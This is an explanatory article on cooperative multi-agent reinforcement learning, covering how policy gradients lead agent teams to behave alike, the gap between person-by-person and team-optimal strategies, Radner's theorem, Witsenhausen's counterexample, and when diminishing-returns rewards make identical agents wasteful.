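# Why Policy Gradients Make a Team of Agents Behave Alike, and How Team-Optimal Strategies Differ from Individually Optimal Ones

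## Background: several learners, one reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to earn more. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to teams, in which several agents act at the same time and all receive the same reward. The agents may be warehouse robots, units in a video game, or language models working on a common task.

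Teams that learn this way often end up with every member doing the same thing, and whether that matters depends on the task. Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of delivery drones. Similar behaviour may be enough if every package goes to one neighbourhood, but if the packages go to different parts of a city, the drones may need to specialise, and sending them all down one route wastes most of the team's effort. This waste may come from the learning rule, policy gradient, which makes an action more likely when a high return has followed it. It may also come from the network that the agents share, or from the reward itself. Telling these possible causes apart takes a few definitions.

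### One agent

At each moment the environment is in some *state*, and the agent picks an *action*, which changes the state. For a single drone, the state might be its position and the addresses it has yet to visit, and the action a direction of flight. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action given what the agent knows. Often the agent receives only a partial *observation* of the state, so its policy depends on the history of what it has seen and done. One complete run is an *episode*, its sequence of states and actions is the *trajectory*, and its total reward is the *return*, $G$. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, which does not affect anything below. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, $J$.

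Policy-gradient methods give the policy adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network, and move them in the direction that raises $J$. The expected return is a sum over trajectories, each one's probability times its return. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of $J$ is itself an average over trajectories, and the agent can estimate it by acting and recording what happens. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability splits into terms for the environment and terms for the policy. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out, which leaves

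$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $h_t$ the history up to then. The gradient of the log-probability is the *score*: the direction in which to push the parameters if the action just taken is to become more likely. The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, plays an episode and then takes a step along the score in proportion to the return. It needs no model of how the environment works.

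When the actions form a short list, the usual policy is a *softmax*. Each action $a$ has a number $x_a$, its logit, and the policy picks $a$ with probability $e^{x_a} / \sum_b e^{x_b}$. With two actions, A and B, only the difference $x = x_A - x_B$ matters, and the probability of A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The score with respect to $x$ is $1-p$ after the agent chooses A and $-p$ after it chooses B. A softmax probability can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 but never equal to either, since that would take an infinite logit.

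### Several agents

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model of a team, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and observations for each agent, state transition probabilities, and a single reward function that depends on the state and all the agents' actions. At every step, the agents act simultaneously, each choosing an action based on its own local history, and the team receives one reward. The total reward over an episode is the *team return*.

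A solution to this problem is a *joint policy*, one policy per agent. The agents draw their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid h_1,\dots,h_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

The product form limits which joint policies a team can follow. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues give an example in which one controller chooses the drink, vodka or milk, and another chooses the food, pickles or cereal. Suppose the best diet is vodka with pickles a tenth of the time and milk with cereal otherwise. Two controllers that randomise separately cannot follow it, because they will sometimes serve vodka with cereal. The restriction matters less if the team only needs a high return. Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic joint policy, which agents can follow without shared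 randomness. Finding that policy is NEXP-complete, and in practice the search grows roughly doubly exponentially with the length of the episode. This difficulty makes it appealing to use methods that only make local improvements to a starting policy.

### The two-site search

A very small team problem shows most of what can go wrong. A prize is at site A with probability 0.6 and at site B with probability 0.4. Two agents each search one site without seeing the prize or each other, and the team earns 1 if either finds it and 0 otherwise. In the vocabulary above, the state is the prize's location, neither agent observes anything useful, and a trajectory is a single choice. Agent 1 searches A with probability $p$, and agent 2 does so with probability $q$.

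| What the agents do | $p$ | $q$ | Expected team return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both search A | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| One searches each site | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both follow the best random policy that they can share | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.76 |

An agent on its own should search A. If both agents search A, the second search is redundant, and the pair earns no more than one agent would alone.

The puzzle is a special case of the problem in Korman and Rodeh's *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (2018), where a treasure is in one of $M$ boxes, with known probabilities, and $k$ searchers look in parallel for some number of rounds. They also explain why anyone would want identical searchers even though splitting up is plainly better. If each searcher is assigned fixed boxes, an adversary who knows where the treasure is can reduce the chance of success to zero by disabling one searcher beforehand.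 If all searchers follow the same random strategy, each remaining searcher still has some chance of checking any box worth searching. According to *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018), at least in the one-round version with sites of different value, the best strategy that all players can share covers as much value as a fully coordinated team, up to a small constant factor.

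### The policy gradient for a team

With a product policy the gradient takes a simple form. The logarithm of a product is a sum, with one term for each agent. If every agent has its own parameters $\theta_i$, then the terms for the other agents do not depend on $\theta_i$ and vanish from its gradient. What remains for agent $i$ is the score of its own actions times the return of the whole team:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\Big].$$

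Peshkin and colleagues derived a result from this that surprised them. If all agents update at the same time and on the same episodes, their separate gradient steps add up to exactly the step a central learner would take on the joint policy, even though no agent knows the others' choices. Learning separately therefore does not by itself make a team collapse onto one behaviour, because each agent is following the gradient of the team's return.

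The theorem guarantees a local optimum, which need not be a good one. Experiments by Peshkin and colleagues include an early case of a team converging on a single behaviour. In a small simulated soccer game, the learning agents faced opposing teams of growing size. Once more than two opponents were chasing the ball, the learners nearly always ran to the front of their own goal and stayed there. That may have been sensible for an outnumbered team, but the researchers could not compute the best possible play, so nobody knows how far this behaviour fell short of it, if at all.

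The formula is exact only on average, so a single episode can be misleading. In the two-site search with $p = q = 0.5$, suppose the prize is at A, agent 1 searches A and agent 2 searches B. The team return is 1. Agent 1 becomes more likely to search A, as it should, but agent 2 becomes more likely to search B by the same amount, although it found nothing. If both agents had searched A, both would have become more likely to do so again, although one search would have been enough. The team return does not isolate an agent's *marginal contribution*, the difference its own action made.

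Part of the noise comes from the size of the return, and a *baseline* removes some of it. In the two-site search the return is never negative, so without a baseline every success reinforces whatever both agents did, while a failure changes nothing because the step is multiplied by zero. Subtracting a typical return from $G$ fixes this. If each agent tosses a fair coin ($p = q = 0.5$), they miss the prize one time in four, so a natural baseline is 0.75. A success then counts as $+0.25$ and a failure as $-0.75$, so a failure now pushes both agents away from the site they searched.

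Subtracting the baseline does not change the expected gradient, because the score averages to zero. At $p = 0.6$, for instance, the agent chooses A with probability 0.6 and score 0.4, and B with probability 0.4 and score $-0.6$, so the average is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) give the short proof for teams in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*. Because the agents draw their actions independently, averaging over the teammates' actions first leaves the calculation for one agent. In the proof, the baseline must be fixed before the agents act. In practice the baseline is usually an estimate of the expected return, learned by a second network, the *critic*. The return minus this estimate is the *advantage*.

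Most current methods let the algorithm use all agents' observations, the true state and a critic for the whole team during training, which typically takes place in a simulator. After training, each agent acts only on its own history.

*TeamFlowRL* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a robot and game-playing system. A central critic computes one advantage for the team, which multiplies each agent's own term in the update. All the agents run the same network and differ only in what they observe and in the random numbers they draw. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) points out that such parameter sharing is the default in the field. Parameter sharing changes the formula only in that there is a single $\theta$, whose gradient is the common return times the sum of all the agents' scores.

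### Shared worlds, copied worlds and repeated samples

The same mathematics covers three settings that differ in how the agents affect one another.

When several drones fly over one city, what one does changes what the others see and what is left for them to do. The Dec-POMDP describes this directly, and it also applies to teams of language models. Chen and colleagues treat the prompt a model receives as its observation and its complete response as its action, with one reward for the team. In one of their test tasks, two models build a bridge in the game Minecraft from opposite sides of a gap.

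Other agents affect each other only through pooled data. Simulators often run many copies of one environment, with an agent in each, to gather experience faster. *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents* (De Paola, Zamboni et al., 2025) studies the case where the aim is pure exploration. The shared reward is the entropy of the agents' pooled state visits, which measures how evenly those visits are spread. Each agent's gradient is again its own score times a common quantity, here the pooled entropy. If all agents follow the same policy, the expected spread is that of a single agent, and running them in parallel mainly saves time. If $m$ agents visit parts of the environment that do not overlap, the pooled entropy exceeds their average individual entropy by $\log m$.

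Repeated sampling from one language model is the simplest case. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice for mathematics and programming questions, which is to draw $k$ independent answers to the same prompt and count a success if a checker accepts any of them. If one attempt succeeds with probability $s$, then at least one of $k$ does so with probability $1-(1-s)^k$, so five attempts at a 20% chance each give about 67%. This measure is called pass@$k$, and the general procedure is called best-of-$N$. The runs are a team in the sense that one success counts for all of them, and a second correct answer adds nothing. Every run draws from the same policy given the same prompt, which in the two-site search amounts to forcing $p = q$. However well the model learns, two such runs cannot earn more than 0.76 unless something, such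 as a different prompt, makes one run differ from the other.

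## Three meanings of an optimal strategy

In the two-site search, the best policy for a lone agent is wasteful when both members of a pair use it. So when someone calls a strategy optimal for a team member, it matters which of three things they mean.

- A policy is *solo-optimal* if it earns the most for an agent that acts alone and receives only the reward for its own result.
- A joint policy is *person-by-person optimal* if no single agent can raise the team return by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.
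- A joint policy is *team-optimal* if no joint policy has a higher team return.

The last two terms come from team theory, a field between economics and control engineering. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) treats "person-by-person optimal" as a synonym for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone. Here, the equilibrium is of a game in which all players receive the same reward. A team-optimal joint policy is always person-by-person optimal, because changing one agent's policy changes the joint policy, and no other joint policy does better. However, a person-by-person optimal policy is often not team-optimal.

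### Two small games

In the two-site search, the pair misses the prize only if both agents are at the wrong site. If they search A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected team return is

$$J(p,q) = 1 - 0.6(1-p)(1-q) - 0.4\,pq = 0.4 + 0.6(p+q) - pq.$$

Holding $q$ fixed, the slope in $p$ is $0.6 - q$. Agent 1 should therefore search A if its partner goes there less than 60% of the time, and B if its partner goes there more often. Both searching A is not person-by-person optimal, because either agent could move to B and raise the return from 0.6 to 1. At $q = 0.6$ the slope is zero and agent 1's choice makes no difference. The best random policy that the agents can share, $p = q = 0.6$, is therefore person-by-person optimal. Neither agent can improve on its return of 0.76 alone, although together they could raise it to 1 by searching different locations.

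A strategy can also fall short of the team optimum when no agent can improve it alone. In a meeting game, two agents each go to the park or the station without talking to each other. The return is 2 if they meet at the park, 1 if they meet at the station, and 0 if they miss each other. Both going to the station is person-by-person optimal, because an agent that switches to the park alone lowers the return from 1 to 0, but meeting at the park is twice as good. Even if both agents shift gradually toward the park, the return falls at first. If each goes to the park with probability $\varepsilon$, the return is $1 - 2\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2$, which stays below 1 until $\varepsilon$ passes two thirds. Solo-optimality does not favor either place, since an agent on its own meets nobody.

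| Joint policy | Team return | Solo-optimal for each agent | Person-by-person optimal | Team-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: both at A | 0.6 | yes | no | no |
| Search: both at A with probability 0.6 | 0.76 | no | yes | no |
| Search: one at each site | 1 | only for the agent at A | yes | yes |
| Meeting: both at the station | 1 | no guidance | yes | no |
| Meeting: both at the park | 2 | no guidance | yes | yes |

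Identical behaviour is wasteful in the search but necessary in the meeting game, so getting stuck at a poor equilibrium is a separate problem from redundancy. Escaping a poor equilibrium is harder in games such as the climbing game, where a failed attempt to coordinate brings a penalty for the team.

### Radner's theorem

For some teams, every person-by-person optimal strategy is also team-optimal. The economist Jacob Marschak started this line of work with *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), which proposed studying teams as a first step towards a general theory of organisations. A team is a particularly simple organisation whose members share one goal but may have different information. *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper by Roy Radner and Marschak from the same year, set out the mathematics, and Radner's theorem appeared in the 1962 journal version.

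The theorem concerns *static* teams, in which no agent's actions affect what another observes. Team theorists usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a return, and the theorem assumes that this cost is differentiable and convex in the agents' actions. Convexity means that the cost of the average of two joint actions is never higher than the average of their two costs. For a return, the matching property is concavity. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, every person-by-person optimal joint policy is team-optimal. If the cost is strictly convex, there is only one such policy.

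The proof is short. Let agent $i$ observe $y_i$ and choose the action $u_i = \gamma_i(y_i)$, and let $\gamma^*$ be a person-by-person optimal joint policy with actions $u^*$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so for any other joint policy $\gamma$,

$$c(\omega,u) \;\ge\; c(\omega,u^*) + \sum_i \nabla_{u_i} c(\omega,u^*)\,\big(u_i - u_i^*\big),$$

where $\omega$ stands for everything decided by chance. Now average both sides over $\omega$ and the observations. Given $y_i$, the difference $u_i - u_i^*$ is a fixed number, because both policies depend on $y_i$ alone. The average slope $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_{u_i} c(\omega,u^*) \mid y_i]$ is zero, since otherwise agent $i$ could lower the cost by adjusting its action after seeing $y_i$. Every term of the sum therefore vanishes, which leaves $J(\gamma) \ge J(\gamma^*)$, where $J$ now stands for the expected cost.

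On a smooth surface, the slope in any direction is a combination of the slopes along the axes. If no agent can improve alone, the surface is level along every axis and therefore in every joint direction. A convex surface that is level at some point has its minimum there.

When the team's return is concave but not smooth, a person-by-person optimal strategy may not be team-optimal. Suppose two people lift a table, each raising one end to a height between 0 and 1. The team earns the sum of the two heights minus twice the difference between them. This return is concave, but it has a crease where the heights are equal. Someone who lifts their end a little further alone gains a little height and loses twice as much to the tilt. Every level position is therefore person-by-person optimal, including the table on the floor, but only the highest is team-optimal.

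When the return is concave, two interchangeable agents can also use the same policy without lowering the best achievable return, provided that averaging their policies makes sense. Swapping the agents' roles in any joint policy leaves the return unchanged, and averaging the original and swapped versions gives both agents the same policy. By concavity, this average earns at least as much as the original. For example, suppose two pumps have a target of 6 units of water, and the team's penalty is the squared shortfall plus the square of each pump's output. Running both pumps at 2 gives the minimum penalty, $4+4+4 = 12$, whereas running one at 4 and leaving the other idle gives $4+16 = 20$.

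Radner's original version also required local finiteness, which is too restrictive for some applications. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) credits Krainak and colleagues with relaxing this condition. Static teams without convexity are much harder to solve. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that simple linear rules are optimal in Radner's special case of Gaussian (bell-curve) randomness and quadratic cost, but that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general static problem NP-hard.

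### When one agent's action changes what another knows

Teams that act over time are rarely static, because one agent's actions often affect what another observes. For example, a drone that moves a package changes what the next drone sees. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) gives a two-agent problem that shows how much this dependence matters.

Chance draws a number $x_0$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Agent 1 sees it and may shift it to a new value $x_1$. Agent 2 sees $x_1$ blurred by Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, does not know $x_0$, and makes a guess $u_2$ at $x_1$. The team's cost is

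$$k^2 (x_1 - x_0)^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2,$$

so shifting is cheap if $k$ is small. The cost is quadratic and convex in $x_1$ and $u_2$, and in a static team linear rules would be optimal. Witsenhausen found the best pair of linear rules and proved that neither agent can improve on it alone: if one agent's rule is linear, the other's best reply is linear as well. The best linear pair is therefore person-by-person optimal.

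It can still be far from team-optimal. When $k = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 10$, the best linear pair costs 0.99. In one such pair, agent 1 leaves the number almost where it was, agent 2 guesses roughly what it sees, and nearly all the cost comes from the noise. The average cost falls to about 0.40 if agent 1 instead shifts every positive number to $+10$ and every negative number to $-10$, and agent 2 guesses whichever of the two values is nearer to its observation. Nearly all of that cost comes from the shifts, because the two values are twenty standard deviations of noise apart and agent 2 almost never guesses wrong. But if only agent 1 makes the change, the cost rises from 0.99 to about 1.39, and if only agent 2 does, it rises to about 41.

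Agent 1's shift now also tells agent 2 where the number is, which control theorists call *signalling*. Radner's proof fails here because it averages the costs of two joint policies over the same distribution of observations, but a new rule for agent 1 changes what agent 2 observes. Yüksel and Saldi show how to rewrite the problem as a static team by giving agent 2 an observation that doesn't depend on agent 1 and moving the dependence into the cost. The new cost then has the noise's bell curve as a factor, and a bell curve is not convex, so the static form loses the convex cost of the original problem.

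The optimum remained unknown for decades. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) identify exactly which values of $k$ and $\sigma$ make linear rules team-optimal. If $\sigma$ is at most ½, linear rules are always optimal. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only if $k$ is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows and is about 1.995 at $\sigma = 10$. Below the threshold, no optimal rule for agent 1 belongs to a broad family of well-behaved functions that includes every function definable by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Good approximations may still exist.

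Witsenhausen also wrote that the problem generally has many local minima. Steepest descent, which works in small steps, can therefore improve a mediocre solution but cannot be relied on to find the best one.

### Why the two-site search gets no protection

The two-site search is static because neither agent's search changes what the other observes, so Witsenhausen's complication does not arise. But it fails Radner's other condition, concavity. The actions "search A" and "search B" can't be averaged, so the natural quantities to average are the probabilities $p$ and $q$, and the return is not concave in them. The joint policies $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both earn 1, but their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, earns only 0.75.

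The return has a saddle point at $(0.6, 0.6)$, where it equals 0.76. If both agents raise or lower their probabilities together, keeping $p = q$, the return drops below 0.76. If they move in opposite directions, so that $p = 0.6 + d$ and $q = 0.6 - d$, the return rises to $0.76 + d^2$. If only one agent changes its probability, the return stays at 0.76.

This is typical of teams that choose from a short list of actions. When each agent makes one choice and draws it independently, the return is linear in any one agent's probabilities, and only the interaction between agents curves it. Any such interaction curves the return upwards in some joint directions and downwards in others. The return is concave only if there is no interaction, meaning that the agents' contributions add up. In that case each agent can ignore the rest, and solo-optimal policies are also team-optimal.

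A learner that follows the gradient may not even reach a person-by-person optimum. Peshkin and colleagues point out that the team's return may have two peaks as one agent's policy varies and its teammates' policies stay fixed. Gradient ascent can stop at the lower peak, although a single large change to that agent's policy would do better.

Current work often accepts a Nash equilibrium as its target. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, study a central agent that directs a large population but can observe only $k$ of its members at a time. Their algorithm alternates between improving the central agent's policy and improving the population's, holding the other fixed each time. They prove that this reaches an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. They settle for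 an equilibrium, which they call locally optimal, because, they argue, agents with so little information cannot follow the policy that would be best with full information. This is true, but an equilibrium may also be worse than the best joint policy that the agents can follow. In the meeting game, where there is nothing to observe, taking turns to improve would leave both agents at the station permanently.

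### More than one best joint policy

The two-site search has two team-optimal joint policies, since it does not matter which agent takes A. In general, if the agents are interchangeable and a team-optimal joint policy assigns them different jobs, swapping the jobs gives another joint policy that is just as good. Five such agents with five different jobs have 120 team-optimal joint policies.

An agent therefore cannot simply "play the optimal strategy". Suppose both agents know that splitting up is best, but each has in mind the arrangement where it searches A. Both then search A and earn 0.6, although each has played its part in a team-optimal joint policy. If each tosses its own coin to choose an arrangement, they earn 0.75 on average. Radner's strictly convex teams do not have this problem, because their optimum is unique and each agent could work it out separately.

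The agents need a convention, such as "agent 1 takes A", and some way for each to know which agent it is. A shared random signal would not raise the best return they can reach, since the average return of several joint policies cannot exceed the return of the best one.

Lack of agreement can even keep a team in a poor equilibrium, as in a game that Peshkin and colleagues use. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, which gives the team 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks $a$ or $b$, and the team earns 10 if they match and loses 10 if they do not. There are again two team-optimal joint policies, one for each letter. If agent 2 picks $a$ with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, agent 1 cannot expect more than 5 from the risky branch and does best to take the safe one. Agent 2 then never has to choose, so it has no reason to commit to a letter, and the team keeps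 earning 5.

In the experiments, gradient learners typically drifted towards this equilibrium at first, but in all ten runs they ended close to 10. A softmax never gives the risky branch a probability of exactly zero, so agent 2 still gained slightly by committing to a letter, and agent 1 eventually had a reason to take the risk.

So agents that learn together can arrive at a convention without discussing it, but the convention is specific to that team. Suppose one training run of the two-site search ends with agent 1 at A and another ends with agent 1 at B. Both teams always find the prize. But if agent 1 from the first team works with agent 2 from the second, both go to A.

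## Which team rewards make identical agents wasteful

Identical behaviour is wasteful when the team gains little or nothing from a second agent repeating the first one's choice. In the two-site search the repeated choice adds nothing, but in the meeting game the team's whole return depends on it.

### Diminishing returns

Let $f(S)$ be the team return when the agents make the set of contributions $S$, where a contribution is something like "agent 1 searches A", and let $f$ be zero when nobody contributes. The return is *monotone* if an extra contribution never lowers it. It is *submodular* if an extra contribution $x$ adds at least as much to a set $S$ as to any larger set $S'$ that contains $S$:

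$$f(S\cup\{x\})-f(S)\;\ge\;f(S'\cup\{x\})-f(S').$$

In the two-site search, agent 2's visit to A adds 0.6 if agent 1 stays away and 0 if agent 1 is already there.

The search is a case of *weighted coverage*, in which the team earns the total value of the sites that at least one agent visits. Every reward of this type is monotone and submodular, as *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) notes for its own test problem. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe drones that earn one point for each distinct object in view. They warn that agents can behave redundantly when a model ignores overlap by adding up their individual contributions, as many team models do.

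Overlap can also depend on timing. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) models drones that monitor traffic. A road's value drops to zero when a drone observes it, then recovers as the information goes out of date, reaching a fraction $1-e^{-\beta\ell}$ of its full value after $\ell$ time steps. A second drone that flies alongside the first therefore adds nothing. With $\beta=0.5$, a drone that follows the same route five steps behind still collects about 92% of each road's value, so drones can share a route with little waste if they stagger their flights.

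### What copying can cost

Suppose there are $N$ agents and $N$ sites, with one site worth 1.01 and the others worth 1 each. The team earns the value of every site its agents visit, counted once per site. A lone agent should go to the site worth 1.01. If all $N$ agents follow this policy, the team earns 1.01, while a team that spreads out earns $N+0.01$. The identical agents therefore earn close to $1/N$ of the optimum.

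The loss can't be larger than this when the reward is monotone submodular and all the agents have the same options. By submodularity, the best team earns no more than the sum of what its members would earn alone, which is at most $N$ times the solo optimum. By monotonicity, the copies together earn at least the solo optimum, so they earn at least $1/N$ of what the best team earns.

Most of this loss occurs because all the agents make the same choice with certainty. If each of the ten agents picks a site uniformly at random, they still share one policy, but they visit $10\,(1-0.9^{10})\approx 6.5$ different sites on average. As the numbers of agents and sites grow together, the share of sites visited falls only to $1-1/e$, or about 63%.

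Ten agents at one site are also not person-by-person optimal, because any of them could raise the team return by 1 by moving to an empty site. If each agent visits one site and can reach all of them, every deterministic person-by-person optimum is team-optimal. Otherwise, some agent could raise the team return by moving from a site it shares to an unvisited site of value, or from a poor site to a better unvisited one.

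### Stable teams earn at least half the optimum

When agents have different options, or their contributions overlap in more complicated ways, a person-by-person optimum can fall short of the team optimum, but not by more than half. Let $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ be a deterministic person-by-person optimum, $o=(o_1,\dots,o_n)$ a team optimum, and $s_{-i}$ the contributions in $s$ of everyone except agent $i$. Then

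$$\begin{aligned}
f(o) &\le f(s\cup o)\\
&\le f(s)+\sum_i\big[f(s\cup o_i)-f(s)\big]\\
&\le f(s)+\sum_i\big[f(s_{-i}\cup o_i)-f(s_{-i})\big]\\
&\le f(s)+\sum_i\big[f(s)-f(s_{-i})\big]\\
&\le 2f(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The first step holds because extra contributions never lower the return. The second adds the optimal contributions to $s$ one at a time, and by submodularity each adds no more than it would if it were the only addition. The third removes $s_i$ from the background, which cannot reduce what $o_i$ adds. The fourth uses person-by-person optimality, which means the return would not rise above $f(s)$ if agent $i$ switched from $s_i$ to $o_i$. The last step uses submodularity again, since each bracket is what agent $i$ adds when it joins last, and these amounts sum to at most the whole return.

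The bound comes from *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies, with Applications to Facility Location, Traffic Routing and Auctions* (Vetta, 2002). *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) proves that it also covers equilibria in which agents randomise. In this paper's model, each player cares partly about its own payoff and partly about the group's. The guarantee stays at one half however the two are weighted, provided that each player's own payoff is at least its marginal contribution and the payoffs add up to no more than the group's total. Under those conditions, a shared team reward has the same worst case as rewarding each agent with its own payoff.

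They also give an example that reaches the bound. Agent 1 can visit A or B, agent 2 can visit A or an empty site, and A and B are worth 1 each. If agent 1 is at A and agent 2 is at the empty site, the team earns 1. Neither agent can improve this by moving alone, because the team would still cover only one valuable site. If agent 1 moved to B and agent 2 moved to A, the team would earn 2.

A gradient learner would probably escape this trap. If agent 1 goes to A with probability $p$ and agent 2 does so with probability $q$, the return is $1+(1-p)q$. Unless the agents start exactly at $p=1$, $q=0$, the gradient pushes $p$ down and $q$ up, towards the optimum. Gradient learners can get stuck, however, if B is worth 0.9 and the formerly empty site 0.1. The poor arrangement then earns 1.1, less than the best arrangement's 1.9, but either agent would lower the return by moving alone. The agents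 already behave differently but have divided the work badly, so a remedy that only makes agents different would not help.

The same guarantee applies to gradient ascent on the agents' probabilities in a one-step problem. Each agent's expected return is linear in its own probabilities, so where the ascent stops, no agent can gain by changing its own policy. *Gradient Methods for Submodular Maximization* (2017) proves the one-half guarantee for a wider class of functions with diminishing returns and gives an example in which a local maximum is worth half the optimum. *Near-Optimal Online Learning for Multi-Agent Submodular Coordination* (2025) improves the guarantee to $1/(1+c)$. Here $c$, the total curvature, is the largest fraction of its stand-alone value that a contribution can lose because of the others. If a contribution can lose at most half its value, then $c=0.5$ and the guarantee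 is two thirds. In the two-site search a second visit can be worthless, so $c=1$ and the guarantee is one half.

If the agents are interchangeable, the guarantee also holds when they share one policy, because by symmetry each agent's slope is the shared slope divided by $N$. A large team that earns only $1/N$ of the optimum in such a problem has therefore not reached a stationary point of its team reward. Its policy may be changing very slowly, or its members may be learning from some other reward.

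The result is less certain to hold in problems with many steps. The proof still works if each agent's "contribution" is its whole trajectory, the agents do not affect one another's movements, and each acts only on its own history. But it then requires that no agent can gain by switching to any other complete policy, and Peshkin and colleagues pointed out that gradient ascent does not guarantee this.

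### The curvature test

Diminishing returns do not always make identical agents wasteful. Suppose two people have one hour each to weed two fields, and each field yields the square root of the total hours spent on it. If both spend their hour on the first field, the total yield is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. If they take one field each, it is 2. It is also 2 if both split their hour equally between the fields, because each field still gets one hour of work.

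*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) gives a test for when specialists earn a higher team reward than identical agents. Each of $N$ agents divides one unit of effort among $M$ tasks. An *inner operator* turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an *outer operator* turns the task scores into the team reward. The *heterogeneity gain* is the best team reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best team reward when all must divide it the same way.

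The test depends on how the inner operator responds to uneven effort. A score is *Schur-convex* if it never falls when the same total effort is spread less evenly among the agents, and *Schur-concave* if it never rises. The maximum is Schur-convex because only the largest effort counts, and the minimum is Schur-concave. A score that depends only on the total, as in the weeding example, is both.

If every inner operator is Schur-concave, specialists have no advantage. Under any division of the work, replacing each agent's allocation with the team average keeps the total effort on each task the same and spreads it evenly, so no score falls. The same averaging argument showed earlier that two interchangeable pumps can run at the same rate without loss.

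If the inner operators are strictly Schur-convex and the reward always rises with every task score, specialists do better than identical agents that spread their effort over several tasks. Rearranging the same total effort on each task so that some agents work on a single task raises at least one score, and therefore the reward. If the best identical plan already puts everyone's whole effort on one task, there is nothing to rearrange. The agents may still gain by specialising in that case, but the theorem does not settle it.

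The outer operator determines whether neglecting a task lowers the team's reward. All the agents may as well concentrate on one task if the team earns only its best task score, but every task needs attention if the team earns its worst.

Suppose two agents divide their effort between two tasks, with the maximum as the inner operator and the minimum as the outer. Each task's score is then the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If both agents put effort $c$ into the first task and $1-c$ into the second, the scores are $c$ and $1-c$, so the reward is at most 0.5. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, both scores are 1 and so is the reward. The gain from having the agents behave differently is therefore 0.5.

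Maximum and minimum do not meet all the strict conditions of the theorem, so Amir and colleagues calculated the gain separately for all nine combinations of minimum, mean and maximum. With at least as many agents as tasks, the results are:

| Outer operator (across tasks) | Inner operator (across agents) | Gain if agents can split their effort | Gain if each agent must pick one task |
|---|---|---|---|
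| Minimum | Maximum | $(M-1)/M$ | 1 |
| Mean | Maximum | $(M-1)/M$ | $(M-1)/M$ |
| Minimum | Mean | 0 | $\lfloor N/M\rfloor/N$ |
| The other six combinations | | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, specialists are useful only because each agent must put all its effort into one task. If agents could split their effort, they could all work on every task. When they can't and all choose the same task, the other tasks get no effort.

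The calculation treats identical agents as making identical choices, which is stricter than following the same policy. The two-site search fits the framework, with the maximum as the inner operator, weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a sum as the outer operator. The gain from letting the agents choose differently is $1-0.6=0.4$. Agents that share a policy but randomise independently can reach 0.76, so requiring a shared policy lowers the reward by only 0.24.

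### What happened when agents learned

Amir and colleagues then trained teams with a standard policy-gradient method, first with all the agents sharing one network and then with a separate network for each. They measured the gain as the difference in return between the two.

In the simplest game, each agent chooses its allocation once and observes nothing. With two agents, two tasks, and effort that agents can split, the learned gain was 0.504 for the minimum of maximums and 0.496 for the mean of maximums, against a predicted 0.5 for both. It was within 0.003 of zero for the other seven combinations. With four agents and four tasks, the two positive gains were 0.690 and 0.722, a little below the predicted 0.75.

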